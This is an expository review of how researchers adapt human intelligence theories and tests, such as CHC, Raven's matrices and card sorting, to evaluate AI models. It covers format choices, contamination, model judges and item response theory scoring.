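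Other tasks go beyond what CHC describes. Auditory processing in people is about hearing, but three-tenths of the AGI domain depends on how natural the system's voice and conversation sound. Retrieval fluency is about producing stored material quickly and easily, but the AGI domain also includes tests of whether a system makes things up, such as a question about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never happened. For image generation, the researchers cite the narrow ability of imagery but concede that the comparison is indirect, because people picture simple things in their heads and usually need tools to show anyone a complicated image. They include it anyway because they consider turning abstract ideas into new images a critical part of general intelligence "in the modern era". This reason concerns what AI systems should be able to do, so evidence from human test scores cannot support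 it.

Hendrycks and colleagues test social ability within other domains rather than as a domain of its own. They test empathy as part of common sense, recognition of facial emotions as part of image captioning, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people know or believe) as part of reasoning. A system with poor social skills would therefore lose a few points in three places, and the ten domain scores would not show why.

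### Other selections from the CHC list

Other researchers have selected a much narrower range of abilities for different purposes. *M3GIA* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) is an early CHC-based test for models that handle both text and images. *CDT* (Mo, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to label the instructions on which developers train language models. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues wanted to judge whether a language model works like a human mind or only gives similar answers. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) presents ChildAgentEval, which adapts the Wechsler intelligence test for children to compare AI agents with stages of human development.

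| Framework | Kept | Dropped or moved | Merged or split | Added | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI definition (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 13 broad abilities, in ten domains | Touch, smell, body sense, psychomotor ability | Gc merged with Gkn; Gs with Gt and part of Gps | Image generation, voice, hallucinations, theory of mind, planning | Cover the mind broadly, without the body |
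| M3GIA (Song and colleagues) | Gf, Gc, Gq, Grw, Gv | Memory, speed, hearing | Gf split into induction, deduction and quantitative reasoning | Real-world problems for each ability | Memory and speed depend on outside technology; few models could hear |
| CDT (Mo and colleagues) | 13 of 82 narrow abilities | Senses, movement, memory, speed, knowledge | Induction split in three | Logical analysis, coding concepts, problem decomposition | Fit the list to text-based models |
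| LAPITHS (Da Pelo and colleagues) | Gq, Gf, Gv, language, sensory/motor ability | Memory and speed moved to another part of the evaluation | Gc, Ga and Grw merged; senses and movement merged | None | Cover a representative range, including the body |
| ChildAgentEval | Verbal ability, Gf, Gv, working memory, processing speed | Abilities outside the ten Wechsler-style subtests | Gf and Gv grouped together | None | Follow an established children's test |

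To design their test, M3GIA, Song and colleagues began with nine broad abilities that they considered well supported and kept five after consulting psychologists. Their selection is close to that of the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet, which also measures five abilities but includes working memory instead of reading and writing. M3GIA has 1,800 multiple-choice questions, 300 in each of six languages (English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Korean). Two-thirds of the questions include an image. The researchers took culture-dependent material from native sources in each language instead of translating it from English.

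They also tested 480 people, fitted a confirmatory factor model to the results, and used that model to calculate a general score for each AI system. The way abilities combine in people therefore determines how a machine's answers are combined into its score. Hendrycks and colleagues instead gave all ten domains equal weight, because fluid reasoning strongly predicts how people do on other cognitive tests but may not predict how an AI system does.

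M3GIA left out hearing because most models available in June 2024 could not process sound, and the researchers planned to add it later. Such choices soon become outdated, and they also make the tested systems look more capable. A model that cannot process sound loses no points for it on M3GIA, whereas GPT-4 scored zero for auditory processing under the AGI definition.

Mo and colleagues cut the list furthest. They started with 82 narrow abilities and removed everything to do with the senses, speaking and movement, which left 33. Removing memory and speed left 24, and removing knowledge, which their framework records separately by subject, left 13. They then added three abilities that matter for programming and following instructions. They also replaced induction with pattern recognition, concept abstraction and hypothesis generation, because the CHC definition of induction was so broad that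 almost any instruction seemed to involve it. This brought the total to 18. Splitting induction is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it is not evidence that the three replacements are distinct abilities, in people or in models.

Da Pelo and colleagues apply their framework, LAPITHS, to Centaur, a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur's developers presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, and Da Pelo and colleagues dispute this. One part of their evaluation is a generality score. They give a system 1, 0.5 or 0 in each of five areas, for full, partial or no coverage, and combine the results as

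generality = 0.5 × (mean of the four cognitive areas) + 0.5 × (sensory/motor area)

Centaur gets 1 for quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning and language, and 0 for visual processing and sensory/motor ability. The mean of its four cognitive scores is 0.75, and averaging that with its sensory/motor score gives a generality of 0.375. With equal weights for all five areas, it would be 0.6. A system that scores 0 for sensory/motor ability can get at most 0.5, which is also what a robot with perfect senses and movement but no cognitive ability would get.

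The researchers say a separate score, Performance Match, will capture memory and speed. It compares a system's accuracy, typical errors and response times with those of people. Response times cover speed, but the formula has no term for memory, so testers can measure it only by choosing tasks that depend on it. The Centaur evaluation places working memory in another part of the framework, which covers whether the model's internal mechanisms resemble human ones. There, Centaur gets credit for keeping information available between two choices, but not for having the limited capacity of human memory. Such a limit counts in a model's favour only if the aim is to imitate people.

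### Lists that do not start from CHC

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) presents Google DeepMind's list of ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier proposals, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition.

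The DeepMind list draws on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models. Researchers can use these methods to study abilities that everyone has equally, which factor analysis misses. The list therefore includes detecting edges in an image, telling one sound from another, and noticing a sudden change in the surroundings. Abilities that nearly all people share are worth testing in a machine because the machine may not have them.

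There is less evidence for DeepMind's grouping, however. The researchers hypothesise that the ten faculties capture what a general system needs, and they call the list a starting point. They do not show that the faculties are separable in people's scores, which CHC researchers have tried to show for the broad abilities. The cognitive profiles in their paper are of hypothetical systems. They acknowledge that good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are still scarce.

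*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) moves further from psychology. Its ten axes include autonomy, tool use, self-revision, coordination with others, embodiment and economic throughput. Chojecki finds models of human cognition useful but insufficient, because people usually define AGI by what it achieves. He still keeps the CHC-based approach in requiring a system to meet minimum standards for memory, accurate retrieval and reasoning before it can reach his higher levels of autonomy.

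### Whether speed belongs in the test

There is a good case for including speed in any battery based on CHC, since processing speed is one of the better-supported broad abilities in people. Speed also matters in practice. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which must identify a hazard in time to avoid it, and note that an assistant that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Hendrycks and colleagues devote a domain to speed, and ChildAgentEval counts how many operations an agent completes correctly within a time limit.

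One objection to testing a machine's speed is that it depends only partly on the machine's thinking. Burnell and colleagues left speed out of their ten faculties because it also depends on hardware and network connections. If a company moves a model to faster chips, its speed score may rise even though its answers stay the same. Nobody can speed up a person this way, so psychologists can treat human speed as a fairly stable trait. A model's speed also depends on its settings. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 often took a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode, and they count this time against the system even on simple tasks.

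Da Pelo and colleagues measure how close a system's speed is to a person's. If a task takes people h seconds on average and the system t seconds, its score is

1 / (1 + |t − h| / h)

When people need 10 seconds, a system that needs 5 scores 0.67, the same as one that needs 15. An instant answer scores 0.5, the same as one that takes 20 seconds. This scoring makes sense for judging whether a model reproduces human thinking, but it would be a strange way to judge how capable the model is.

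Speed can still affect scores in a battery that has no separate speed domain. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, set time limits for retrieval fluency, typically 60 seconds, and mark down conversation with long delays. Burnell and colleagues recommend recording response speed across all the faculties, which is easier to justify than a separate domain. A tester can then report how long each kind of task took and on what hardware, without counting a faster chip as a cognitive gain.

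### Whether to separate storage from retrieval

CHC's split between storage and retrieval comes from people's test scores, but it has a more direct basis in language models. Developers put knowledge into a model during training and may then leave its weights unchanged, so the model can recall a great deal without being able to store anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 no credit for storage but two-thirds of the available credit for retrieval fluency. A single memory score would have made both models look mediocre at storage and retrieval alike, hiding their complete failure at storage.

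*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reduces the ten AGI domains to two components, fluid and crystallized, to keep its mathematical model simple. It groups storage and retrieval with knowledge, reading and mathematics, while acknowledging that CHC treats them as distinct abilities. This reduction may be convenient in an equation, but it is a poor basis for diagnosing what a system cannot do.

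Song and colleagues make the main argument against testing storage. They left memory out of M3GIA because it depends heavily on technology outside the model, such as databases, which an engineer can attach or remove without changing the model. To address this, Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools and ask the questions in a new session, so that the model cannot rely on a long record of the conversation instead of storage. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the components and outsiders may be unable to separate them. The two approaches could give the same product very different memory scores, and a tester has to choose between them before starting.

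Burnell and colleagues also distinguish learning from memory, rather than short-term from long-term memory, because the latter two are mechanisms of the human brain that a machine may not have. A system fails at learning if it recalls old facts well but cannot take in a correction, and at memory if it takes in the correction but later loses it. Either failure could produce a wrong answer on the storage tasks of Hendrycks and colleagues, in which a tester teaches the system something and asks about it after 48 hours' worth of other experience. Adding a question soon after the teaching would help distinguish the two, though Burnell and colleagues warn that learning and memory may be hard to separate in practice.

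### Whether to include the body

*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) argues for leaving physical abilities out of a CHC-based test of AI. A system could score 95% on such a test and still lack motor control, a sense of touch or the ability to find its way through a real building. The paper treats this as a limit of scope, because the test is meant to measure intellectual abilities and researchers can assess physical ones separately. Carroll took the same view when he drew up his own list of abilities.

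Da Pelo and colleagues reply that embodiment is central to human cognition, citing cognitive and neuropsychological evidence. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), which uses the same five areas, concludes that systems without sensory and motor abilities lack the full range of human general cognitive abilities. This is a fair reason to include the body in a test of human-likeness, but it does not justify giving the body half of the generality score, and nothing in CHC theory suggests that proportion.

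Some proposals cover physical abilities only in part. Burnell and colleagues count motor control as part of generation, but leave touch and smell out of their detailed list because it is unclear how important these senses are for intelligent behaviour. They add that both could be very useful to a system that cooks or works in a factory. Hendrycks and colleagues test reasoning about physical action without requiring the system to act. In one question, the system is shown a suitcase and several coloured lines and must choose the line the zipper should follow. This may be enough to support a claim about cognition, but a system that answers correctly may still be unable to close the suitcase, so its ability to do physical work needs a separate test.

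### Whether a human list can reveal abilities that people lack

Hendrycks and colleagues start from human abilities because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. A list based on human evidence also has the advantage of not being designed to suit current AI systems. It includes abilities that ordinary AI benchmarks can easily miss, such as remembering a new acquaintance's name two days later.

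A list of human abilities leaves out any ability that no human has. Burnell and colleagues mention two that AI systems already possess, perceiving distance by LiDAR, which uses reflected laser light, and generating images directly. They also discuss the less obvious case of perceiving text. People take in text through another sense, usually sight, while a language model receives it as tokens, which are numbered chunks of text. This makes reading easier in one way, because the model does not have to pick out letters and words from an image, but it also causes errors that literate adults rarely make, such as miscounting the letters in a word. Burnell and colleagues therefore treat text perception as a separate ability and suggest, as a minimum standard, that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

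This gap matters little for a definition of human-level AI, which only requires that a system can do what well-educated people can. It matters more if readers treat the result as a full account of the system's abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define "pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen, and "cyberwarfare AI", which could carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. They note that such systems could arrive before AGI, so a low score on the human list is not evidence that a system is harmless.

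## Adapting human test items for a language model

Most intelligence tests are designed for a person sitting opposite an examiner who shows pictures, reads out lists and hands over blocks. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale for AI models. It had to drop Block Design, Coding and Cancellation, which require hand movements, and so had no score for processing speed. For the remaining items, a tester has to choose between text and images and between multiple choice and free answers, and decide whether to allow tools. The tester also decides how many of its earlier moves the model can see, how long it may reason, and whether the items are published, private or new. Any of these decisions can change which ability the test measures.

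In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) faced nearly all of these problems when they built NeuroCognition, a benchmark based on three tests that psychologists use with people. They tested ten models released in 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

### The three tests in NeuroCognition

Raven's Progressive Matrices, published in 1938, is the classic matrices test of fluid reasoning. The test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom-right one missing and chooses the missing figure from eight options. The image version in NeuroCognition has 140 items from RAVEN, a public set of computer-generated matrices. For the text version, Haznitrama and colleagues wrote a program that fills 200 grids with strings of characters. For example, the strings in each row might be 3, 5 and 7 characters long,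 and every string in the bottom row might start with a digit. The missing string must then have seven characters and start with a digit. The score is the share of items answered correctly.

In the spatial working memory test, the player searches eight boxes for a hidden token, opening one box at a time. When the player finds the token, the program hides another in a box that has not yet held one, and the game ends after eight tokens or 64 guesses. The hard version has 12 boxes and two kinds of token, so the player has to make 24 finds within 144 guesses. In the text version the boxes have numbers. In the image version they are squares on a grid, and the player answers with coordinates. A third version adds written feedback to the image. The score is

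(tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − errors / valid guesses)

A player makes an error by opening a box that can no longer hold a token, reopening a box already found empty before a new token has appeared, or naming a box that does not exist. Answers that the program cannot read do not count as valid guesses. A player who finds all 8 tokens in 30 valid guesses, with 6 errors, scores 1 × (1 − 6/30) = 0.8. A sensible guess that finds nothing does not lower the score, so luck has little effect. But errors count for less in a longer game, since 6 errors in 60 valid guesses would give 0.9.

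The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures cognitive flexibility, which is not a separate broad ability in CHC theory. The player matches a card to one of four others by an unstated rule (colour, shape or number of symbols) and is told only whether the match was right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without notice. The player scores 5/g for a rule completed in g guesses and 0 for an unfinished rule, and the test score is the average over all the rules. A player who loses one guess to the change and then makes five correct matches scores 5/6, or 0.83, so even a very good player usually scores well below 1. The hard version adds the card's background colour as a fourth possible rule.

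Nine people took the text matrices and eleven took the other two tests. For the image matrices, Haznitrama and colleagues cite an average human score of 0.814 from the original RAVEN study. The table gives average scores on the hard versions of the other two tests. The models always saw a record of their earlier moves.

| Hard version | People, no record of moves | People, with record | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
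|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial memory, text | 0.838 | 0.970 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.983 |
| Spatial memory, image | 0.891 | 0.957 | 0.631 | 0.793 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Spatial memory, image and text | 0.845 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.265 | 0.017 |
| Card sorting, text | 0.792 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.776 | 0.773 | 0.825 |
| Card sorting, image | 0.737 | 0.813 | 0.794 | 0.806 | 0.710 | 0.077 |

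### Text or image

Card sorting allows a fairly clean comparison between text and images, because the text describes the same attributes that the image shows. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.825 with text and 0.077 with images. The text version shows that the model can give up an old rule, though a tester who used only images would conclude that it cannot.

The matrices are harder to interpret. Averaged over the seven layouts in the image set, people got 81% right, the best model, Qwen3-VL-235B, got 49%, and GPT-5 got 28%. On the text matrices, people got only 43% and GPT-5 got 54%. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that both versions measure fluid reasoning because fluid reasoning is defined as independent of the form of the problem. But counting vowels and comparing shapes are different problems, and the definition doesn't show that both sets of items measure fluid reasoning equally well.

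In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) presented the same puzzles as numbers and as images. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles modelled on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the puzzles when the grids came as rows of numbers, with one number per colour, but only 6% when they came as images. People, who saw images, solved 73%.

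The researchers also asked for the rule in words, and the answers show that accuracy can understate or overstate how often a model finds the intended rule. When given images and programming tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29%. When it was given text, about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on something the designers had not intended, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted shapes partly by the arbitrary numbers that stood for their colours. Converting an image into text can therefore add clues that a person looking at the image would not have.

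Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote 39 algebra problems about balanced scales and presented each in words and as an image. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 35 in words and 27 as images. The researchers attribute this kind of gap to the models' architecture, but their own results cast doubt on that explanation, since the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 38 of the 39 in both forms. Gemini 3.1 Pro did less well at spotting what was missing from a picture, with 80% correct.

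In CHC terms, an image item tests visual processing as well as reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that a model's failure on Raven's matrices or ARC does not show that it cannot reason, because people have an evolutionary head start of 500 million years in vision.

 

A tester who wants to measure reasoning should therefore give both versions and report the results separately. Hendrycks and colleagues do something similar for working memory, which they test in text, sound and images, and across these forms.

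### Multiple choice or free answer

With eight options, a test-taker can rule out wrong answers and will get 12.5% right on average by guessing, whereas a free-answer item requires them to construct the answer. When Haznitrama and colleagues switched the text matrices from multiple choice to free answers, GPT-5's score rose from 54% to 60.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56% to 38.5% and Grok 4 Fast's fell from 69% to 55.5%. People averaged 43% with multiple choice and 44% with free answers.

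With 200 items, the standard error of such a difference is about 5 percentage points, so GPT-5's gain of 6.5 points could be due to chance, but the two falls are too large for that. GPT-5 reasoned before answering, whereas the researchers had switched reasoning off for the other two models. This difference may explain the opposite changes in score as much as the answer format does.

Multiple choice can also turn a memory test into a reading test. In the Wechsler Digit Span test, an examiner reads out up to nine digits and the examinee repeats them from memory. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues instead print a list of up to 1,600 digits above four nearly identical lists, and the model picks the one that matches exactly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 18 items right. This shows a useful ability to compare long strings accurately, but it is little evidence of memory span in the human sense, because the digits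 stay in view throughout.

Longer free answers leave more room for slips. ConceptARC counts a grid as correct only if every cell matches. When o3 received the puzzles as text and could use tools, it beat people on counting puzzles, which often need just one short row (80% for o3, 61% for people). It did much worse than people on puzzles that require cleaning up a pattern and reproducing the rest of the grid (47% for o3, 89% for people). People worked in an editor with a copy button, while the model had to write out every cell, so part of that gap may come from copying errors.

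### Tools on or off

Without tools, the three models that Beger and colleagues tested scored between 4% and 6% on ConceptARC images. When the models could write and run Python code, o3's score rose to 29%, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gained less than two percentage points. The models often used computer vision software to work out the size of the grid, which was hard for them to judge from the image. On the text versions, tools made no difference to o3's score and slightly lowered the other two models' scores.

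When a model uses tools on image items, its score partly measures its programming ability. That score is reasonable for judging whether a product can do a job, but it is a poor measure of the model's own visual processing.

### The record of earlier moves

In the usual version of the spatial memory test, a person has to remember which boxes they have opened. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so in a game with many turns, the software around it has to send the earlier moves again each time. Otherwise, the model has no record of which boxes it has opened.

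Haznitrama and colleagues defend this change by dividing working memory into maintenance (holding information in mind) and manipulation (selecting and updating it to reach a goal). They argue that supplying the record removes the need for maintenance but still tests manipulation. *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (2026), which introduces a set of games for models that handle text and images, similarly argues that the model's context already stores what it has seen, so the difficulty is in using it.

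The argument fits the human results well. People averaged 0.900 on spatial memory without the record and 0.981 with it, and they blamed most of their errors on forgetting which boxes they had opened. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models struggle to manipulate information they already have, whereas people's difficulty is remembering it. Their main evidence is that GPT-5's score on the hard version rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when they added text to the images, although the text contained no new information about the state of the game.

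But GPT-5 scored 1.000 on the hard text-only version, which had just as many boxes and tokens to track. If it were bad at manipulating information, it should have failed there too, so its trouble with the images more likely comes from reading them. Working memory doesn't seem to explain the weaker models' errors either. On the hard version with images and text, o4-mini spent an average of 110 of its 144 guesses on places with no box, and GLM 4.6V gave about 120 answers that the program could not parse. Haznitrama and colleagues class such errors as failures of basic skills, not of working memory.

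The hard text version is better evidence that a model has trouble with manipulation, because it has no images to misread. GLM 4.5V scored only 0.536 on it, but some of the difficulty may come from finding the relevant moves in a long record. When the program added a summary of the game at every turn, the same model scored 0.851, although the average gain across the eight models tested was not statistically significant.

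With the record supplied, the test measures how well a model works out the current state of a game and acts on it. The fair comparison is then the human score with the record, 0.981, rather than the score without it, 0.900. The record matters less in card sorting, where it never contains the rule, and people improved only from 0.782 to 0.838 with it.

The eleven participants each played with and without the record, and the gain was clear enough to show that it helps, but the sample is too small to provide norms and includes only people aged 18 to 29. Only nine people took the matrices. Their multiple-choice scores had a standard deviation of 0.167, so the 95% confidence interval for their average is roughly 0.30 to 0.56. GPT-5's score of 0.54 is inside that range, so the study cannot show whether it beats an average young adult. The sample is somewhat more useful for showing which versions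 people find hard, since the participants largely agreed on this. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had an order of difficulty similar to the human one. For the other eight models, the correlation with the human order was near zero or negative.

### How much reasoning to allow

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the tester can limit its length. This works rather like the time limit in a human test, because a tight limit makes the score depend partly on how concisely the model reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast used up their output allowance on some matrices, so Haznitrama and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning for that test. A model that reaches the limit may have been able to solve the problem with a higher one.

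More reasoning does not always improve scores. Switching off reasoning in four models that allowed it raised their scores on the multiple-choice text matrices, perhaps because longer reasoning made them more likely to be misled by wrong options. It had no consistent effect on free answers or images. In the ConceptARC study, raising o3's reasoning effort from low to medium improved its score on text from 68% to 77% but did not help on images, where extra reasoning is of little use if the model has misread the grid.

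### Published, private or new items

A test is contaminated when its items, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. This can turn a reasoning item into a knowledge item, because the model may recall an answer that a person would have to work out. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) describes two systems, only one of which has trained on material related to an IQ test. That system may score higher even if the other is better at everything else, and such overlap is hard to check for because training sets are now so large.

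Rewording test items is one way to check whether a model has memorised them. A model that understands a question should do about as well when the wording changes, but one that has memorised it may not. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) gave six models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, in their original wording, in paraphrase and in an indirect form. Average accuracy in both law and ethics was 20 percentage points lower on the indirect form than on the original, the largest drops of any subject. Memorisation may not explain all of this, since an indirect question can be harder.

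In a small test on ARC, whose puzzles are closer to Raven's matrices, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves every puzzle's rule unchanged. Over two runs, GPT-5.2's score fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on the first ARC set, and from 22–23% to 13–17% on the harder second set. They infer that training on ARC puzzles has made the model dependent on the usual digits. The model may handle digits better than punctuation for other reasons, and the result doesn't prove that it remembers particular answers. Still, a drop of about 14 points on the first set is a good reason not to treat the standard score as a pure measure of reasoning.

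Another check is to ask the model about the items directly. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) gives a model the name of a psychological questionnaire and an item number, and asks for the item's text. Other researchers show the model an original text among altered copies and see which it prefers. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of models' geographic knowledge, shows why this comparison needs a control. GPT-6 Luna preferred the original in 47.2% of cases, against 25% by chance, but it did so equally often with descriptions that nobody had published. It must therefore have been responding to the style of the text rather than recalling it from memory.

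Keeping test items private prevents a model from answering most of them from memory. An early version of o3 scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort on 100 ARC puzzles that the test's makers had kept mostly private. However, the model could have practised on hundreds of published ARC puzzles, and using private puzzles of the same kind does not remove that advantage.

Generating new items also ensures that the model has not seen the exact puzzles before. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that produces new puzzles around ConceptARC's 16 concepts, partly because the originals have been public since 2023. They checked 1,600 of the new puzzles by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. Each puzzle has ten test grids instead of the original three, which makes it harder to succeed with a rule that fits only by chance.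 The best of the openly downloadable models they tested got 63% of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on more than 24% of the puzzles. If a model had an independent 63% chance on each grid, it would get all ten right about 1% of the time. The much higher observed figure suggests that the best model finds a reliable rule for some puzzles, while on many others its rule works for only some of the grids.

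NeuroCognition uses newly generated text matrices, box games and card games, but takes its image matrices from a dataset that has been public since 2019. Contamination would therefore be most likely to raise scores on the image matrices. The models did badly on those, so contamination is unlikely to explain why they did better on text.

New items do not hide the nature of the test. The card-sorting instructions name the Wisconsin test and state that an incorrect answer may mean the rule has changed. The human participants also knew that the rule would change from time to time, so the comparison with the models is fair in this respect. But examiners normally give no such warning, because the original test partly measures whether people discover that the rule can change.

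## Scoring the answers and comparing them with human norms

After a model answers the items, the tester marks each answer and turns the marks into a result. A program can mark the answers by checking for an exact match with a stored answer, or a human rater or another language model can mark them. The result can be a raw percentage, a percentile or IQ based on human norms, or an ability estimate from item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for the difficulty of each item.

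### Marking the answers

Exact match takes little computation, is repeatable, and works well for multiple choice. With free answers, though, a correct answer can score 0 because of its wording. This happens if the stored answer is "Paris" and the model writes a full sentence naming Paris as the capital of France. Testers can avoid some of these errors by asking for a fixed format or by extracting the answer before comparing it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses an extraction pattern for multiple choice and an "equality checker" model for other answers, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

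Human raters can accept any correct wording, but they disagree with one another. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), qualified markers made 291 judgements on 72 exam answers. Their agreement averaged 0.55 on weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two markers typically differed by about 0.7 marks on each judgement. The best fine-tuned model's agreement with the examiner reached 0.73, which shows only that it followed one examiner's standard closely.

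A model judge reads the question and the answer, usually with a reference answer, and returns a grade. The reference answer helps a great deal. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that, with a reference answer, even a small model, Qwen3-4B, agreed with human graders about as well as they agreed with each other. Judges do worse when answers can be partly right. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), strict agreement with a human annotator was 69% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for a small Llama model that was not given the question.

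The choice of judge can also change which system looks best. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared several rules for turning a model's stated confidence into a probability of being right. Leaving the stated confidence unchanged looked better when humans graded the answers, but adjusting it looked better when the answers were graded by exact match. One judge model, Terra, gave no grade for 8 to 13% of the answers under the usual prompts. A tester who compares systems should therefore use the same judge for all of them and report how many answers it did not grade.

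Researchers can easily check a judge model by giving it answers whose correct grades are already known. *SanSi* (2026), a study of question answering, used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to grade about 13,300 different answers. The judge marked as correct all 9,144 that matched the stored answer word for word. The study also moved 499 answers to the wrong questions, and the judge marked all of them incorrect. A judge that fails these checks is unusable, but passing them doesn't show that it grades borderline answers well.

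### From marks to a reported score

The raw percentage is the easiest result to understand, but it depends on how hard the items are. A model that scores 80% on an easy test may be weaker than one that scores 40% on a hard test. A percentile or IQ avoids this problem by comparing the model's score with the scores of people who took the same test, using the conversion described in the first section. This comparison requires good norms, which most AI benchmarks do not have.

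Item response theory estimates a test-taker's ability and the properties of the items together. In its two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The difficulty is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination is how sharply the item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. With a = 1, b = 0 and θ = 1, P is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. A weaker test-taker with θ = −1 has a 27% chance on the same item. If a = 2, the two chances become 88% and 12%, so the item tells the tester more about which of the two is stronger.

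Software estimates ability by finding the θ that makes the observed answers most probable. Suppose a model gets an item with b = 0 right and an item with b = 2 wrong, and a = 1 for both. The probability of this result is 0.50 × 0.88 = 0.44 at θ = 0, and it is also 0.44 at θ = 2. It is highest halfway between, at θ = 1, where it is 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53. If the model gets both items right, the probability keeps rising with θ without reaching a peak, so the answers indicate high ability but set no upper limit on it.

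*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that items far from a test-taker's level also give little information. The information an item gives about θ is a²P(1 − P). With a = 1, this is 0.25 when the item's difficulty equals the test-taker's ability, and 0.018 when the item is four units too easy. About 14 such items give as much information as one well-matched item.

The method needs many test-takers. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which used 1.7 million answers from students, kept only items with at least 50 responses. AI researchers often have fewer models than that, so their estimates can be unstable. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) randomly split a set of models in half and picked the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half of the models. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on one benchmark and 38%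 on another. Statistical assumptions that limit extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

The zero point of θ is normally the average of whoever took the test. If the test-takers were a representative sample of people, θ = 1 corresponds to an IQ of 115. If they were all models, it means one standard deviation above those models' average. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) put a version of GPT-4o at about −1.8 on items from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. That score is relative to other models, so it cannot be converted to an IQ of 73.

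The formula also ranks all test-takers in a single order. As *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out, a model with a higher θ has a higher predicted chance of answering each item correctly. This does not fit cases where one model is better with text and another is better with images, so a tester should estimate θ separately for each ability.

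### What went wrong in Reddy's study

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) tested nine models on items labelled with four CHC abilities. It marked all 1,800 answers both by exact match and with a model judge, which was Claude Sonnet 4 for most models, and calculated IQs with both the standard formula and item response theory. The two sets of marks correlated at only 0.175, and the paper concluded that human cognitive frameworks are fundamentally incompatible with language models.

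The table below gives his results for five of the models. The last column is the average of his four exact-match scores.

| Model | IQ, standard formula | IQ, item response theory | Judge: Gf | Judge: Gc | Judge: Gq | Judge: Grw | Exact match, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 121.4 | 80.7 | 67% | 36% | 80% | 66% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 115.0 | 115.0 | 78% | 56% | 98% | 84% | 52.0% |
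| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84% | 48% | 97% | 76% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.2 | 102.9 | 44% | 25% | 51% | 0% | 40.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.0 | 85.0 | 79% | 62% | 86% | 80% | 49.5% |

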